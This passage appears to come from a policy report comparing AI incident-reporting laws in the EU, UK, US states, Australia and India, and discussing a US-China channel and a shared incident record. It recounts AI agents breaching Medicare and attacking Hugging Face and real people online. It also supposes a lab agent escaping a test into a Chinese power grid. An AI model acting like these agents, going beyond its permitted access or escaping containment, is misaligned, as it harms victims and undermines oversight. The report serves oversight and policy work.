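It also exposes a weakness in laws that make the victim responsible for reporting. Since 2022, CERT-In's rules have required organisations to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. That deadline is among the shortest anywhere, but it starts only when the organisation finds out. If an agent leaves no visible damage and its developer says nothing, the victim has nothing to report and breaks no rule. Requiring developers to report doesn't entirely solve this, because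 they may also be slow to notice, but they have the logs of what their agents did.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's AISI is one of the most experienced government bodies for testing AI, but it depends on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests. In *Guardrails for Growth*, the House of Commons committee on business and science called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of parliament. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten gaps that the committee found in existing safeguards. One is the lack of any duty to report incidents and near misses. Another is weak control over how companies train, test and contain models before release, when most of the 2026 incidents happened.

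The committee wants a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and testing or block a release. This would go further than Australia's announced plan, which relies on duties and penalties. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met that threshold.

The government had not taken up this plan by the autumn. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September lists no bill on the most advanced models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for a comprehensive AI bill, with a single regulator.

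Any British reporting duty should arguably apply to whoever runs the agent, including a government. In July, agents run by AISI attempted attacks on real people and projects on the internet. AISI published its own account, but a law that applied only to companies would not have required it to report the attempts.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

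The Commission can start by requesting documents and information from a developer. A company that ignores a formal request, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine. It can also have experts evaluate a model, or order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

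A voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply with the Act, sets more exact deadlines. Companies that follow it send a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 10 or 15 days for most other serious harm.

These powers may not cover everything that happened in 2026. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Copying unpublished statistics or private code may not qualify. The Act also generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI's research prototype, which accounted for most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, never went on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in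 the attack, did, so the Commission would have a better claim to ask about that model's role.

In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the research institute Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) identify a different gap. They argue that cybersecurity rules assume a human attacker, an operator whom investigators can identify and an attack that proceeds in sequence, and that these assumptions all fit agents poorly. Their example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted 1.5 million agent accounts within days of its launch in January 2026. Only about 17,000 people were behind these accounts, an average of nearly 90 each, so it was hard to trace who was responsible for what an agent posted.

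The paper came out on 6 July, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. That attack supports the paper's argument fairly well, because hundreds of agents worked at once and the victim could not tell whose they were. But the agents turned out to belong to a single, identifiable operator, OpenAI, which had detailed records. Nobody at OpenAI had connected its own agents with the attack. A duty to monitor and report would solve much of this problem for laboratory incidents, but attacks by criminals using open-weight models would remain hard to trace.

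Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to monitor agents in real time, invest in defences that use AI, and depend less on American models. As evidence of that dependence, they cite a US export-control directive, in force when they wrote, that made Anthropic suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals. A government that relies on a company's model for defence may hesitate to order the model withdrawn, and may lose access to it because of a US government decision. The Australian committee raised a similar concern about export controls, including those of close allies.

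### Reporting duties compared

The table separates duties in force from those that governments or parliamentary committees have only proposed. It includes India for contrast, because India's general rule applies to the organisation that suffers an incident.

| Government | What must be reported | Who must be told | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
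| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California | Critical safety incidents | The state | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | In force |
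| New York | Safety incidents | The state | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| United States (federal) | Control incidents | Victims and specialist government centres | None fixed | None | Voluntary |
| Australia | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents | Federal government | Not decided | Not decided | Proposed; bill planned for 2027 |
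| United Kingdom | Incidents and near misses | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | Recommended by a parliamentary committee |
| India | Cyber incidents, by the organisation affected | CERT-In | 6 hours from noticing | Fine or imprisonment | In force, but not specific to AI |

Australia's proposal covers the widest range of behaviour of any mandatory scheme, but it is one of the least developed. The California and EU laws set deadlines and penalties but have narrower definitions.

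A deadline also does less than it appears to, because it normally starts when the developer discovers the incident. The total delay has two parts:

total delay = time to discover + time to report

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the incident and another 29 to notify the government. The government would have heard after 57 days under New York's 72-hour limit, or after 69 under California's 15-day limit. No reporting deadline could have brought the total below 54 days, because until then OpenAI did not know there was anything to report. In the New South Wales case, OpenAI gave notice within 48 hours, which suggests what monitoring can add. Governments that want early warning therefore need to require developers to monitor their agents as well as report what they find.

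The EU and California require developers to report incidents to a public authority, which may or may not warn the organisation affected. This makes little difference when the victim is a government website, but a private company or a city police department would depend on the authority to tell it. Reports of the Australian plan suggest that companies may also have to inform affected parties, which would be an improvement if the final bill includes it.

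Most of these duties also rely on the authority being ready to act on a report. OpenAI's email sat in a mailbox for nearly 36 hours, so a 24-hour deadline for companies would achieve little unless someone is on duty to read their reports.

### The US-China channel and the UN Security Council

Agents can enter systems in countries where their developers have no office and no legal duties, so some governments have looked for agreements with one another. On 25 September, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement of 26 September.

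The channel could be valuable if an agent's attack looks like the work of a state. For example, an American laboratory's agent might get out of a test and enter a Chinese power company's control system. The company's security staff would see a skilled intruder using American servers, and their government might suspect American intelligence. A quick message identifying the laboratory and the agent could prevent a dangerous response.

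But an official can pass on only what the government knows. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, and until then the US government would have had no reason to think an American company was involved. If China had asked, an official might have denied it in good faith, which could have made matters worse when the truth came out. The channel would work much better if laboratories in both countries had to report such incidents to their own governments quickly, but US federal guidance leaves this voluntary. China might also doubt a true explanation, because a government that had ordered an attack could falsely blame a laboratory's agent.

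On 23 September, two days before that announcement, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The briefing created no obligations, and the United States opposed new international structures at the same meeting. The council can pass resolutions that bind all member states, but the United States and China each have a veto, so it could impose rules on AI laboratories only if neither vetoed them.

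Albanese also called for global safeguards after the Medicare breach. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, points out that the breach exposed a series of gaps in Australia's own defences. Australia can work on both, but closing an old portal would take much less time than negotiating a treaty.

### The case for a shared record of incidents

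A more modest form of cooperation would be for governments and developers to share a record of incidents. The same model or supplier can cause trouble in several countries, and a government that knows of only one case may take it for bad luck. Seeing the cases together would let it look for a common cause. The record could also give agencies early notice of a flaw that agents have exploited in another country, so that they could fix it.

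Before the summer's disclosures, The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) found that definitions of an AI incident were inconsistent, that detection came too late, and that it was difficult to give companies a good reason to disclose. All three problems appeared again in 2026.

A useful record of incidents would need a common definition and a fixed unit for counting them. Each entry should at least give the dates when the event happened, was discovered and was disclosed, to show whether the delay was in discovery or disclosure. Entries should also record what the agent had been asked to do, so that readers can tell the agent looking for medicine statistics from one that was being tested on hacking.

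Secrecy is the main practical obstacle to a shared record of incidents, because governments are reluctant to reveal weaknesses in their own systems. Australia withheld the full review of the Medicare breach even while calling for more openness from AI companies. Incident-response teams could share technical details confidentially and immediately publish the dates, the developer and the general kind of failure. CERT-In and its counterparts already exchange warnings about ordinary cyberattacks, so they could probably start such a record without a new treaty. It would still be incomplete if developers could choose which incidents to report.
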